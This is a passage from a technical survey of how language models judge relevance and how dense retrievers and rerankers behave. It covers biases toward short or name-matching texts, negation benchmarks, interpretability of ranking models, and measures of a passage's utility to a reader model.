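A single grade for relevance hides what the judge was looking for. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, split it into four criteria, each of which a language model grades from 0 to 3 in a separate prompt:

- exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query
- coverage: how much of the passage is about the query and related topics
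- topicality: whether the passage is about the same subject as the whole query
- contextual fit: whether the passage provides relevant background

A final prompt combines the four grades into one. A simpler version adds them up instead, and a total of 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0.

With the small Llama 3 8B, the version with a final prompt had one of the highest taus in LLMJudge, at 0.95. But its individual labels were off by two or more grades for 1,009 of 4,412 pairs, and 92% of those labels were too high.

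It is also unclear how much the separate criteria add. On the LLMJudge data, topicality alone did as well as all four criteria together. On the 2020 data, each of the other three did better alone than all four together (taus of about 0.91, versus 0.87). If almost any criterion produces a similar ranking of systems, a high tau is weak evidence that the model is measuring four different things.

Farzi and Dietz take some of their reasoning from Saracevic, and link contextual fit to decisions in a person's task. But the prompts still contain only the query and the passage. A model can judge whether the relocation clause provides background on gym cancellation, but not whether it would help this particular user. (Other researchers have language models label usefulness for training, usually meaning usefulness to a reader model.)

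### Agreement with assessors and agreement with users

One of Farzi and Dietz's examples is the query "do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?" One passage warns that overcooking makes lobster tails tough and chewy, but doesn't mention size. The assessor and the model both gave it a 2, which counts as perfect agreement even though the passage doesn't answer the question.

How closely a language model agrees with users depends on which labels it and the assessors disagree about, as well as how often they disagree. Suppose a model and an assessor agree on 80% of "relevant" or "not relevant" labels, and the assessor and the user also agree on 80%. If the model differs from the assessor on exactly the labels where the assessor differs from the user, it agrees with the user on 100% of the labels. If it differs from the assessor only where the assessor and the user agree, it agrees with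 the user on 60%.

Researchers need labels from users to find out which case is closer to the truth, and Microsoft had some. According to Balog and colleagues, its researchers chose their prompt by how well the model's labels matched feedback from searchers, and found that the model did substantially better than hired labellers. This is the best evidence here that a language model can get close to what users want, although it comes from Microsoft's own searchers and a private version of GPT-4. Those searchers had also typed their own queries, whereas with an agent the judge may be given only a sub-query that the user never wrote.

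## Controlled tests of what trained retrievers reward

Experiments on a trained retriever can show what it learned from its labels, which can't be determined from the labels alone. In a paired-document test, the retriever scores two texts for the same query, and the texts differ in only one property. For example, two gym pages might contain the same sentences, but one states the relocation waiver at the start and the other at the end. If the first page scores higher, the position of the waiver must be the reason. Ordinary benchmarks can't isolate causes like this because two real documents usually differ in many ways.

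### Short texts, early answers and matching names

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked facts as two entities and the relation between them. For example, a template turns the fact that Albert Einstein was educated at the University of Zurich into the query "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They kept only queries for which a single sentence contained both the name in the query and the answer, so that they could move this evidence sentence and control everything else in the document.

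They made 250 pairs for each test and scored them with six bi-encoders. In the four tests below, both versions contain the answer.

| Property | Version that scored higher | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence followed by the rest of the document |
| Position | The evidence sentence comes first | The evidence sentence comes last |
| Literal match | Uses the same short name as the query | Uses a longer form of the name |
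| Repetition | Adds two sentences that repeat the name | Adds two sentences without the name |

The researchers measured each effect with a t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error (the standard deviation of the differences divided by √250). Values above 1.97 are unlikely to arise by chance. For the retriever Dragon+, the t-statistic in the literal-match test was 16.62, so the average difference was about 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the version with the matching name scored higher in roughly 85% of pairs.

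Another test compared a document that opened with the evidence sentence to one that opened with a sentence naming the entity but not the answer. Most of the models scored the document with the answer higher, but often by a less consistent margin than when they favoured short texts or matching names. The original Contriever, trained without labelled data, tended to score the document without the answer higher. This makes sense because its training on excerpts from the same document rewards a shared subject rather than an answer.

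The four preferences in the table aren't necessarily mistakes. A person who wants one fact may well prefer the one-sentence version, and a text that names something early and often is usually about it. The preferences become a problem when a retriever gives them more weight than whether the text contains the answer.

Fayyaz and colleagues combined them in one test. One document contained the entity's name twice and a sentence about the entity that didn't answer the query. The other contained the evidence sentence between two copies of the same four sentences from an unrelated document. They also added two newer designs: ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for every token, and ReasonIR-8B, a bi-encoder trained for queries that require reasoning.

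| Retriever | Pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever, RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, and 0.4% is one pair out of 250, so the models were consistently wrong. Training for reasoning helped only a little.

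But the researchers built this test to be hard. In one pair, the sentence naming the publisher of a video game sits in the middle of a text about a town in Nigeria. Few real documents look like that. A bi-encoder also has to represent the whole text in one vector, which will mostly reflect the town. The percentages therefore don't measure how often real searches fail. On Natural Questions, Dragon+ had a recall at 10 of 74% in a collection of 2.7 million passages.

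The researchers also looked at 60 retrieval failures before designing the tests. They noted a long document as a problem in 33, a missing answer in 19, and position in only two. This small preliminary sample suggests that brevity matters much more in practice than position.

The retrievers' failures can make the reader model less accurate. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it received the document with the answer. It did about as well with the document that the retrievers scored higher as with no document. When the researchers added a false answer to that document, nearly every retriever still ranked it first in every pair, and GPT-4o did worse than with no document. Anyone who profits from being retrieved, such as the shop in the gym example, could therefore gain from writing for the retriever instead of the reader.

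### Where the preferences come from

If contrastive training rewards whatever distinguishes positives from negatives, changing the positives should change what the retriever prefers. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this for the position of the answer in a document. They divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts, had GPT-4o-mini write queries that could be answered from only one part, and checked the queries with three rerankers. They then trained eight language models as bi-encoders, each on four datasets of about 41,000 examples. The answer was always at the beginning in one dataset, always in the middle in another and always at the end in a third. The fourth mixed all three positions equally.

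All eight models did best when the answer was in the position they had been trained on. Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity to position by dividing a model's nDCG for its worst position by its nDCG for its best and subtracting the result from 1. On a test with short passages, BERT scored 0.281 when trained on early answers and 0.136 when trained on the even mix of answer positions. Across the models and tests, the even mix reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, without making retrieval worse overall.

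This is strong evidence because the researchers changed only the training data. MS MARCO's relevant passages tend to come early in documents, so a retriever trained on them learns that early text is more likely to be relevant. Synthetic data may have the same problem. Of the 481,236 queries that passed the rerankers' check, 70% were about the beginning of an article, and Yu and colleagues had to discard most of them to balance the datasets.

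*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) discusses other shortcuts besides position, including giving higher scores to formal writing and to text written by language models.

Agents usually write their own queries, so it matters whether rewording a query helps. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the queries in 200 of the Re-DocRED pairs for each of the four properties. Averaged over six retrievers, the t-statistic fell 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. Brevity still had the strongest effect, and rewriting did not solve the problem when several properties were combined.

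The 54% drop is in the t-statistic, which falls when the average difference shrinks or when the differences become more variable. Goyal and colleagues found that rewriting worked mainly by making scores more variable, so the average advantage of a short text may have shrunk by much less than 54%.

Some preferences come from what a language model learned before it was trained to retrieve. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, paired sentences that were identical except for the answer. They first measured how much higher a probability each model gave the standard answer than an alternative. This difference correlated positively with the standard answer's advantage in retrieval for all eight retrievers, from 0.21 for the 2020 retriever DPR to 0.52 for the 4B version of Qwen3 Embedding.

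In a harder version, the standard answer appeared in a sentence about the wrong relation, while the other sentence expressed the right relation with an alternative answer. The correlations were weaker but still positive, between 0.13 and 0.30.

Avigad and colleagues used only short template sentences and single-token answers, so the effect could be different in real documents. It is still a concern for agents, which often search because the model's knowledge may be out of date. If a company has replaced its chief executive, a retriever with this bias will tend to favour pages that name the old one.

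### Negation

NevIR, a benchmark by Orion Weller and others, tests whether retrievers respond to negation. Each item has two nearly identical documents that differ by a negation, and two queries that each match one of them. A gym version might pair "Members who relocate abroad owe no charge" with "Members who relocate abroad owe a charge". One query would ask for gyms that waive the charge and the other for gyms that collect it.

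A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. A model that ignores negation will rank the same document first both times, so it will get only one query right and receive no credit. Scores well below 25% are therefore a sign that the model hardly responds to the negation.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original tests and added newer models:

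| Model | Type | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | word counting | 2.0% |
| DPR | bi-encoder | 6.5% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | bi-encoder | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | bi-encoder | 39.0% |
| RankLLaMA | cross-encoder | 31.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | cross-encoder | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | language model that reorders a list | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | language model that reasons first | 77.3% |

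People got 100%. Most bi-encoders scored below 25%, which is a problem because they usually decide what a reranker gets to see.

Training on NevIR examples raised NevIR scores to about 50% for a bi-encoder and about 75% for a cross-encoder. The improvement mostly didn't transfer to ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?". Only the cross-encoder improved on both. Ordinary search could also get much worse. The bi-encoder version with the best NevIR score had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.06 on MS MARCO. Selecting a version for both tasks raised this to 0.20, with almost the same NevIR score. *E-SENS* (2026) leaves the retriever unchanged. Instead, it splits the query into parts and lowers the scores of documents that match what the user wants to exclude.

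NevIR gives the model only two documents, but a search engine has to rank many. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) put the pairs back among other search results. Their retrieval system gave 70% of the weight to a bi-encoder from the Qwen3 Embedding series and the rest to two word-based methods. It ranked the right document higher for 52.3% of queries but got both queries right for only 10.8% of pairs, because it usually put the same document first for both queries. Reranking the top 20 results with a cross-encoder raised the share of pairs with both queries right to 43.4%, and reranking with Qwen3-14B, which reasons before grading, raised it to 59.0%.

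The experiment also showed that a ranker can improve on a paired test while becoming worse at retrieval. Bian and colleagues trained another ranker only on NevIR pairs, and it ordered the two documents correctly for 56.6% of queries, slightly more than the original system. But the right document's average rank worsened from 4 to 92, so an agent that reads five results would almost never see it.

### Conditions attached to a query

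Users can also state what kind of document they need. In FollowIR, Weller and others attached instructions that changed which documents counted as relevant, and found that retrieval models largely ignored them. They scored models with p-MRR, which compares rankings before and after the instruction changes. It runs from −1 to +1, and a negative score means documents moved in the wrong direction (*Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, 2026). Promptriever, a bi-encoder trained on queries with detailed relevance criteria, was an attempt to fix the problem. It got only 18% to 20% on NevIR, so training a model to follow instructions doesn't automatically teach it to handle negation.

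The benchmark InfoSearch tests six conditions: audience, keyword, format, language, length and source. Each query has a plain version, one with a condition, and one with the opposite condition. The main measure, WISE, is positive when rankings move the right way and negative when they move the wrong way. *Every Clause Counts* (Ahmed and Al Musaddiq, 2026) collects results in which GPT-4o averaged 33.5, the best open reranker averaged 14.5, and several rerankers scored below zero. BM25 scored −42.1 for keywords, probably because a request to exclude a word adds that word to the query, and BM25 rewards documents that contain it.

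Ahmed and Al Musaddiq suspected that part of the problem was asking a model to judge topic and conditions together. Their system splits the query into a topic and separate conditions, has a language model estimate the probability that a document matches each one, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a user wants official documentation. A forum post with a 95% chance of being on topic but only a 5% chance of being official scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. A manual with an 85% chance of being on topic and a 95% chance of being official scores about 0.81.

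This system averaged 50.9 on WISE but −4.0 when it used only the topic, so the gains came from checking the conditions. With the same judge, separate questions scored 47.6 and a single combined question scored 32.9. The model could often detect whether a document met a condition, but lost this information when it had to produce one overall judgment.

The comparison with GPT-4o is less clear. Ahmed and Al Musaddiq chose their document attributes with InfoSearch's six conditions in mind, and GPT-4o scored higher on a stricter measure, 32.1 to 19.2. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may handle combined instructions much better. But even a perfect system of this kind can only check conditions that the agent includes in its sub-query.

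### Inside the models

These experiments treat the model as a black box, but other researchers have traced which parts of the network produce the score. Most current rankers are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens. A token attends to another when it receives information from it through a head.

Activation patching measures what a single attention head contributes. Researchers run the model on two copies of a document, one ending in a filler word and the other in a query word. They then rerun the first copy with one head's output replaced by its output from the second. If the score rises to that of the second copy, the head carries the information about the added word. In 2024, Catherine Chen and others used this method on TAS-B, a bi-encoder with 72 heads, and found four that track how often query words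 occur.

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads and found that the model processed word frequency in similar places for Spanish and Chinese texts. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found three of the four heads and signs that repeating a word adds less each time, as in BM25.

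Activation patching shows that a head matters, but not where its information goes. Path patching isolates the direct connection between two parts of the network, a sender and a receiver. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original document and save the output of every part.
2. Do the same for the changed document.
3. Run the original document again, but give the sender its output from the changed document. Hold all other parts at their original values, except the receiver, and save the receiver's new output.
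4. Run the original document once more with the receiver's new output, and measure how much the score changes.

Researchers start with the final score as the receiver and find the heads that affect it directly. They then treat those heads as receivers to find what feeds into them.

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, used this method on a 12-layer cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They found three groups of heads:

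- 13 matching heads, mostly in the early layers, connect each query word to identical or similar words in the document. Their output also reflects the document's length and the smaller effect of repeated words.
- Two heads in the later layers spread information about the rarest query words to the rest of the query.
- Four heads near the end collect the matches for the final score. Three of them attend mostly to rarer words and the fourth to common ones.

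The model stores the rarity of words in its embedding matrix, the table that holds each token's initial vector. Lu and colleagues tested this by editing the table. For the query "computer science department number", making "computer" count as rarer should raise the score of a document that just repeats "computer". Edits like this had the expected effect over most of the range they tried.

They then tried to predict the model's scores with a simple formula:

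score ≈ Σᵢ (aᵢrᵢ + bᵢmᵢ + cᵢrᵢmᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the stored rarity of query word i, and mᵢ is how strongly the matching heads connect it to the document. Lu and colleagues fitted the weights a, b and c to the model's scores. The last term multiplies rarity by matching, much as BM25 does, but mᵢ also counts similar words. On held-out MS MARCO queries, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the model's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25. When they fitted the formula to queries from 12 other datasets, grouped by length, the median correlations were 0.84 for the formula and 0.46 for BM25.

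A correlation of 0.84 means the formula accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores. Some of the formula's advantage over BM25 is unsurprising, since it uses values from inside the model. The remaining variation also matters for ranking, because the formula's average nDCG was 0.45 and the model's was 0.51. Lu and colleagues note that other formulas based on matching words might fit too, and that they did not examine the layers' other main components. Their test documents also differed only in matching words and length, so the method was bound to find the parts of the model that process those features.

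Still, this model learned something similar to BM25 from the passages that MS MARCO's editors used in their answers. As with BM25, the word "abroad" would add little or nothing to the relocation clause's score if the sub-query didn't mention moving.

Other cross-encoders show similar patterns. *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2025) studies the BERT reranker that Nogueira and Cho introduced. The reranker's early layers mainly match words, and its middle layers match meanings in context. When the researchers stopped the document's tokens from attending to each other, nDCG fell from 0.81 to 0.67, so the reranker relies on context as well as matching.

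*The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) studies RankLLaMA, a larger reranker built on the 7B version of Llama 2. Its developers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Perlman and colleagues could therefore remove the additions from selected attention heads and see what the model lost.

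Training raised the model's nDCG from 0.199, about what a random order would give, to 0.911. Keeping the attention changes only in layers 10 to 18 (out of 32) preserved more than half of this gain, provided all changes to the other components were kept. The groups of layers that improved ranking more also tended to show larger increases in attention to rare words (correlation 0.92) and in attention between document and query (0.71). Attention to identical words mostly decreased, but the study didn't measure matches between different words with similar meanings.

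These correlations don't prove that attention to rare words caused the improvement. The ranking tests also used only 50 queries, each with one relevant passage and at most 99 random ones. Matching a few rare words is often enough to distinguish a relevant passage from random ones, but telling the relocation clause apart from the general policy page might depend on something other than rare words.

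A model may also contain information about relevance that doesn't show up in its answers. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) gave six language models UMBRELA-style prompts and trained simple classifiers to predict human relevance labels from the models' internal activations. The classifiers worked best on the middle and later layers, and for several models they agreed with the human labels at least as well as the models' own answers did. The classifiers learned to predict assessors' labels, so this result doesn't show that the models encode what users want.

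### Models that reason

Newer retrievers and rerankers show these patterns to different degrees, depending largely on whether the model reads the query and document together. ReasonIR-8B, which still compares a separate vector for each, failed 92% of the pairs in the combined test by Fayyaz and colleagues. Cross-encoders, which read both together, seem much less sensitive to where an answer appears, according to earlier work that Yu and colleagues cite. The models that reasoned before ranking also had the best NevIR results in both studies.

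*Rank1* (2025) describes a reranker trained on more than 600,000 examples of reasoning written by the language model R1. The reranker followed instructions better than earlier ones, although its training queries came from MS MARCO, so written reasoning can teach a model things that the original labels don't. The attention-head studies above didn't examine rerankers that write out their reasoning, so we can't assume that these rerankers score passages with something like BM25.

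Reasoning is also slow. According to *ReasonIR* (2025), the 7B version of Rank1 can be a few hundred times slower than ReasonIR-8B, so it is practical only for a shortlist. In the experiment by Bian and colleagues, the top 20 contained both documents of the pair for 96% of queries, but the whole collection had only 2,081 passages. With hundreds of millions of documents, a bi-encoder that misses a "no" could leave the right document off the shortlist much more often.

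## Experiments on what helps the language model that reads

To find out whether a passage helps a reader model, researchers can run the model with and without the passage and compare the answers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn this comparison into a definition. For a passage d, a reader model L and a query q, the reader utility of the passage is

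u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, no passage))

Here L(q, d) is the model's answer when it has the passage. Acc is 1 if the answer contains a stored correct answer and 0 otherwise. Utility is therefore 1 when the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it does the opposite, and 0 when it doesn't change whether the answer is right.

A correct passage can have zero utility if the reader model already knows the answer. For example, if the gym belongs to a large chain, the model may have learned from the chain's terms during training that a member who relocates abroad owes nothing.

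| Passage | Answer without it | Answer with it | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation clause | nothing | nothing | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Outdated policy | nothing | $200 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Shop's promotional page | nothing | nothing | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The clause answers the question, but it gets the same score as the shop's advertisement. For a model that had never seen the terms and guessed "$200", the clause would have a utility of 1. Utility also depends on the prompt. An agent prompted to answer only from retrieved documents can't answer without the clause, so the clause is useful in that case too.

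### Passages that help one model and not another

Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured how useful passages were to Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on six datasets. A retriever fetched 20 passages per question, and each model answered with each passage separately. On three of the datasets, the researchers also tested passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions.

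| Passages the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| All 20 retrieved | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Those useful to Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Those useful to Qwen3-8B | 65.9 | 74.6 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| Human-chosen evidence | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| Those useful to the model itself | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
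| The same, with human-chosen evidence among the candidates | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

Each model did best with its own useful passages, and human-chosen evidence was often second best. On TriviaQA, the models scored 96% to 97% with their own passages and 88% to 91% with the human-chosen ones. On the MS MARCO questions, they scored 68% to 76% with their own passages and 60% to 71% with the human-chosen ones.

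On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, only about half of the human-chosen passages were useful to a given model. The researchers also read passages that were useful to a model but that the annotators hadn't marked. Most of these helped answer the question, and the annotators had probably never seen them. Models from the same family had more useful passages in common than models from different families.

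Predictably, a model's own passages came first, because they had already turned a wrong answer into a right one on the same test that then scored them. A working system can't choose passages this way because it doesn't have the stored answers, so these scores are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve.

Models need different passages largely because they can answer different questions unaided, and this also helps explain the poor results with another model's passages. If Llama can answer a question unaided, no passage can have positive utility for Llama, so its set for that question is empty. On TriviaQA, Llama answered 75.5% of the questions without passages and Qwen3-8B answered 59.2%. So for at least 16% of the questions, Llama answered correctly without passages, Qwen3-8B didn't, and Llama's set was empty. This could account for most of Qwen3-8B's drop from 94.7% with its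 own passages to 73.7% with Llama's.

Differences in comprehension may also matter. Among the human-chosen passages, those that helped a model tended to have lower perplexity for it, meaning that the model could predict their wording more easily. Zhang, Bi and colleagues take this as a sign that some correct passages are harder for a model to use. The evidence is only a correlation, and the models are small by current standards.

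Retrieval can also make the model wrong on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. After receiving all 20 passages, Llama correctly answered only 85.4% of the questions in Natural Questions that it could answer without them. The figure was 62.9% on 2WikiQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles.

### Why models can't pick out their own useful passages

A working system has to predict a passage's utility without the stored answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues asked each model to choose the passages that would help it, with a prompt that required the information to be both useful and new to the model. They scored the choices by F1, which combines the share of chosen passages that were useful with the share of useful passages that the model chose. The best prompts reached only 50% to 54% across the six datasets.

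The models' choices were also nearly interchangeable. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 59.0% with the passages it chose itself and 59.8% to 60.2% with those chosen by the Qwen models. It scored 76.2% with the passages that were actually useful to it. Weaker models often did slightly better with a stronger model's choices than with their own. The models could apparently identify passages that would help readers in general, but not the ones that would help them in particular.

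A likely reason is that a model can't predict which passages are useful to it without also predicting whether it would have answered correctly without them. When a model is confident in a wrong answer, its confidence gives no sign that a passage would help. The models also chose too many passages for questions where none was useful, which fits this explanation. The better prompts had the model draft an answer from the retrieved passages, then judge each passage against the draft. This probably makes different models' judgments even more alike, since they can compare a passage with a draft in much the same way.

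Signals from inside the model gave mixed results. Ranking passages by how likely each one made Llama's draft answer gave an nDCG of 61.3% over the top five, compared with 52.3% for the retriever's original order. Ranking them by Llama's attention to each one gave only 38.2%, and a passage can get a lot of attention because it is misleading.

### Relevant but harmful, irrelevant but helpful

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, studied what they call distracting passages, which match the question's topic but don't contain the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a distracting passage might describe the horse of his first wife, Joséphine. Given only the correct passage, Llama 2 answered 56% of questions from Natural Questions correctly. Adding one distracting passage reduced this to between 43% and 46%, depending on the order of the passages.

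Passages picked at random from Wikipedia seemed to have the opposite effect. With four retrieved passages, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly, and adding 15 random ones raised this to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts and sentences made of random words also raised accuracy. If this were true of language models in general, a developer might want a retriever to return some irrelevant text on purpose.

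The effect mostly came from the test set-up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and then looked at the models' outputs. The original prompt set a limit of five tokens per answer, and the program cut off every output after 15 tokens. With these limits, Llama 3 scored 15% with just the correct passage and 69% with 12 random passages added. About three quarters of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores, and these became less common as the prompt grew longer.

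Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, allowed answers of up to 100 tokens and removed the restrictive instructions. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with only the correct passage and 85.1% with 14 random ones added. The other four models also did about the same or slightly worse with the random passages. Under a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from random passages, but the others didn't. A passage's measured utility can therefore depend as much on the answer format as on the passage itself.

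Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the test of distracting passages only in the original set-up, so the size of that effect could be inflated as well. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, provide a better estimate. They gave a model one irrelevant passage and told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

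distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE", given the query and the passage

If a model answered from memory, the measure would also count that as distraction, so they used it mainly to compare passages for the same query. They then tested models on Natural Questions with an irrelevant passage next to the correct one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models.

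| Reader model | Correct passage only | With a weakly distracting passage (effect below 0.2) | With a strongly distracting passage (effect above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

Across all seven, a strongly distracting passage lowered scores by about 6 to 11 points. In one case, the question was which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting one said many people wrongly believe that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and Falcon 3 3B gave that movie as its answer.

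Better retrieval makes the remaining mistakes more harmful. The irrelevant passages that a retriever ranked highest were the most distracting on average, and adding a reranker made the top ones even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker score highly has a good chance of misleading the language model too. In the gym example, a retriever that gets better at matching the topic stops returning the home exercise page long before it stops returning the outdated policy.

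Distraction also varied less between models than the results on utility might suggest. Passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others. This makes sense if a passage's usefulness depends on what the model doesn't already know, while its power to mislead depends mostly on how plausible it looks. Developers could therefore screen out misleading passages once for many reader models, or train the reader to resist them. When Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on strongly distracting passages, its accuracy on one dataset was 49.7%, compared with 42.1% after fine-tuning on ordinary retrieved passages.

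### Scoring the whole set of passages

Benchmarks normally give a harmful passage zero credit, the same as a harmless one. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a score that can go down:

UDCG = σ[(sum of positive utilities + γ × sum of negative utilities) / k]

Here k is the number of passages and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The weight γ is usually 1/3, so harm counts a third as much as an equal amount of help. Suppose the relocation clause has a utility of 0.9, the general policy 0.3, the outdated policy −0.6 and the shop's page 0. The number inside the brackets is then (1.2 − 0.2)/4 = 0.25. Replacing the outdated policy with another page with a utility of 0 raises it to 0.3, although neither page helps. This simple version ignores the order of the passages, but the paper also has a version that learns a weight for each position.

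Adding up separate utilities fails when passages help only in combination. If a question needs facts from two pages, each page alone may leave the answer unchanged, so both can have zero utility. Cooper's definition of relevance avoids this problem because it considers groups of sentences. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It matters for agents because they often have to combine information from several documents.

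*Sufficient Context* (2024) instead gives a language model the question and all the documents, and has it decide whether the documents together are enough to infer the answer. The paper also sorts readers' answers into correct, wrong and abstaining. Acc scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as 0, but only the wrong answer could lead the gym user to pay a fee they don't owe.

### How much of relevance carries over

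Developers could keep using relevance labels if the labels predicted reader utility well. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, tested whether they do, using Llama 3 8B and the TREC Deep Learning queries. They measured an answer's quality by its similarity to the closest passage that NIST's assessors had judged relevant, and defined utility as the relative improvement in quality over an answer written without passages.

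On the 2019 queries, five relevant passages improved the answers by 12.5%, a reranker's top five improved them by 9.9%, and five irrelevant passages made them 0.6% worse. But for individual queries, nDCG had only a small positive correlation with utility, and the correlation shrank as the model received more passages. Some highly relevant sets helped very little, but Tian and colleagues found no irrelevant sets that helped a lot.

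If anything, this test favours relevance, since a model that has just read the relevant passages tends to write something similar. Even so, the results suggest that a passage usually has to be relevant to help, but that relevance is often not enough. Improving a retriever's relevance also seems to help less and less. In most comparisons, the reranker's results were statistically indistinguishable from those from a set of only relevant passages.

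### Training retrievers on what helps the reader

REPLUG, a method from 2023, trains a retriever on answer likelihood, the probability that the reader model assigns to the stored answer after seeing a passage. It works as follows:

1. The retriever fetches some candidate passages and scores them.
2. The reader model computes the likelihood of the stored answer with each passage in turn.
3. The training program converts the likelihoods into shares U(d) that add up to 1, and does the same with the retriever's scores to get R(d).
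4. Training adjusts the retriever to reduce the gap between the two, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ U(d) log[U(d)/R(d)].

Suppose the reader's shares are 0.7 for the relocation clause, 0.2 for the general policy and 0.1 for the outdated policy, while the retriever's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The gap is 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3), or about 0.58. It falls to zero when the shares match, so the ideal score is log U(d) plus a constant for each query. Minimizing this gap trains the retriever to match each passage's effect on one reader model, given somebody's stored answer, whereas contrastive training on human labels trains it to match annotators' choices.

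Atlas (2023) also trains its retriever on signals from the reader. Later papers cite it for both answer likelihood and the reader's attention to each passage. The poor result for attention above is a reason to prefer likelihood, though that experiment ranked passages directly by attention instead of training a retriever on it.

eRAG, a method from 2024, gives the reader one document at a time and scores the resulting answer with the task's own measure, such as whether it matches the stored answer. That score becomes the document's label. Unlike reader utility, the label doesn't subtract the score without a document. The documents for a single query stay in the same order either way, because the subtraction takes the same amount from each. But if the model already knows what the gym charges, the shop's page gets a full score from eRAG, so a developer who treats every high-scoring document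 as a positive would train the retriever on advertisements.

All these methods need stored answers. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, replaced the answers with a language model's judgment. For each MS MARCO query, Qwen 2.5 32B selected an average of 6.2 passages as relevant from 31 candidates. It then drafted an answer from these and kept an average of 2.9 that it judged useful for the draft. When a retriever is trained on several positives per query, a bad one can have too much influence, so the researchers changed the loss function to reward the total probability of all the positives instead of requiring each one to score high.

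The table compares versions of the same bi-encoder, each trained on one kind of label. It shows their mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO's human labels, their average nDCG on 14 BEIR datasets, and how often Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the stored answer on Natural Questions when given the top five passages. All figures are percentages.

| Training labels | MS MARCO | BEIR | Answers on Natural Questions |
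|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 38.6 | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| Answer likelihood (REPLUG) | 33.8 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| Usefulness, judged by Qwen | 35.3 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| Usefulness, then 20% of the human labels | 38.2 | 44.7 | 43.4 |

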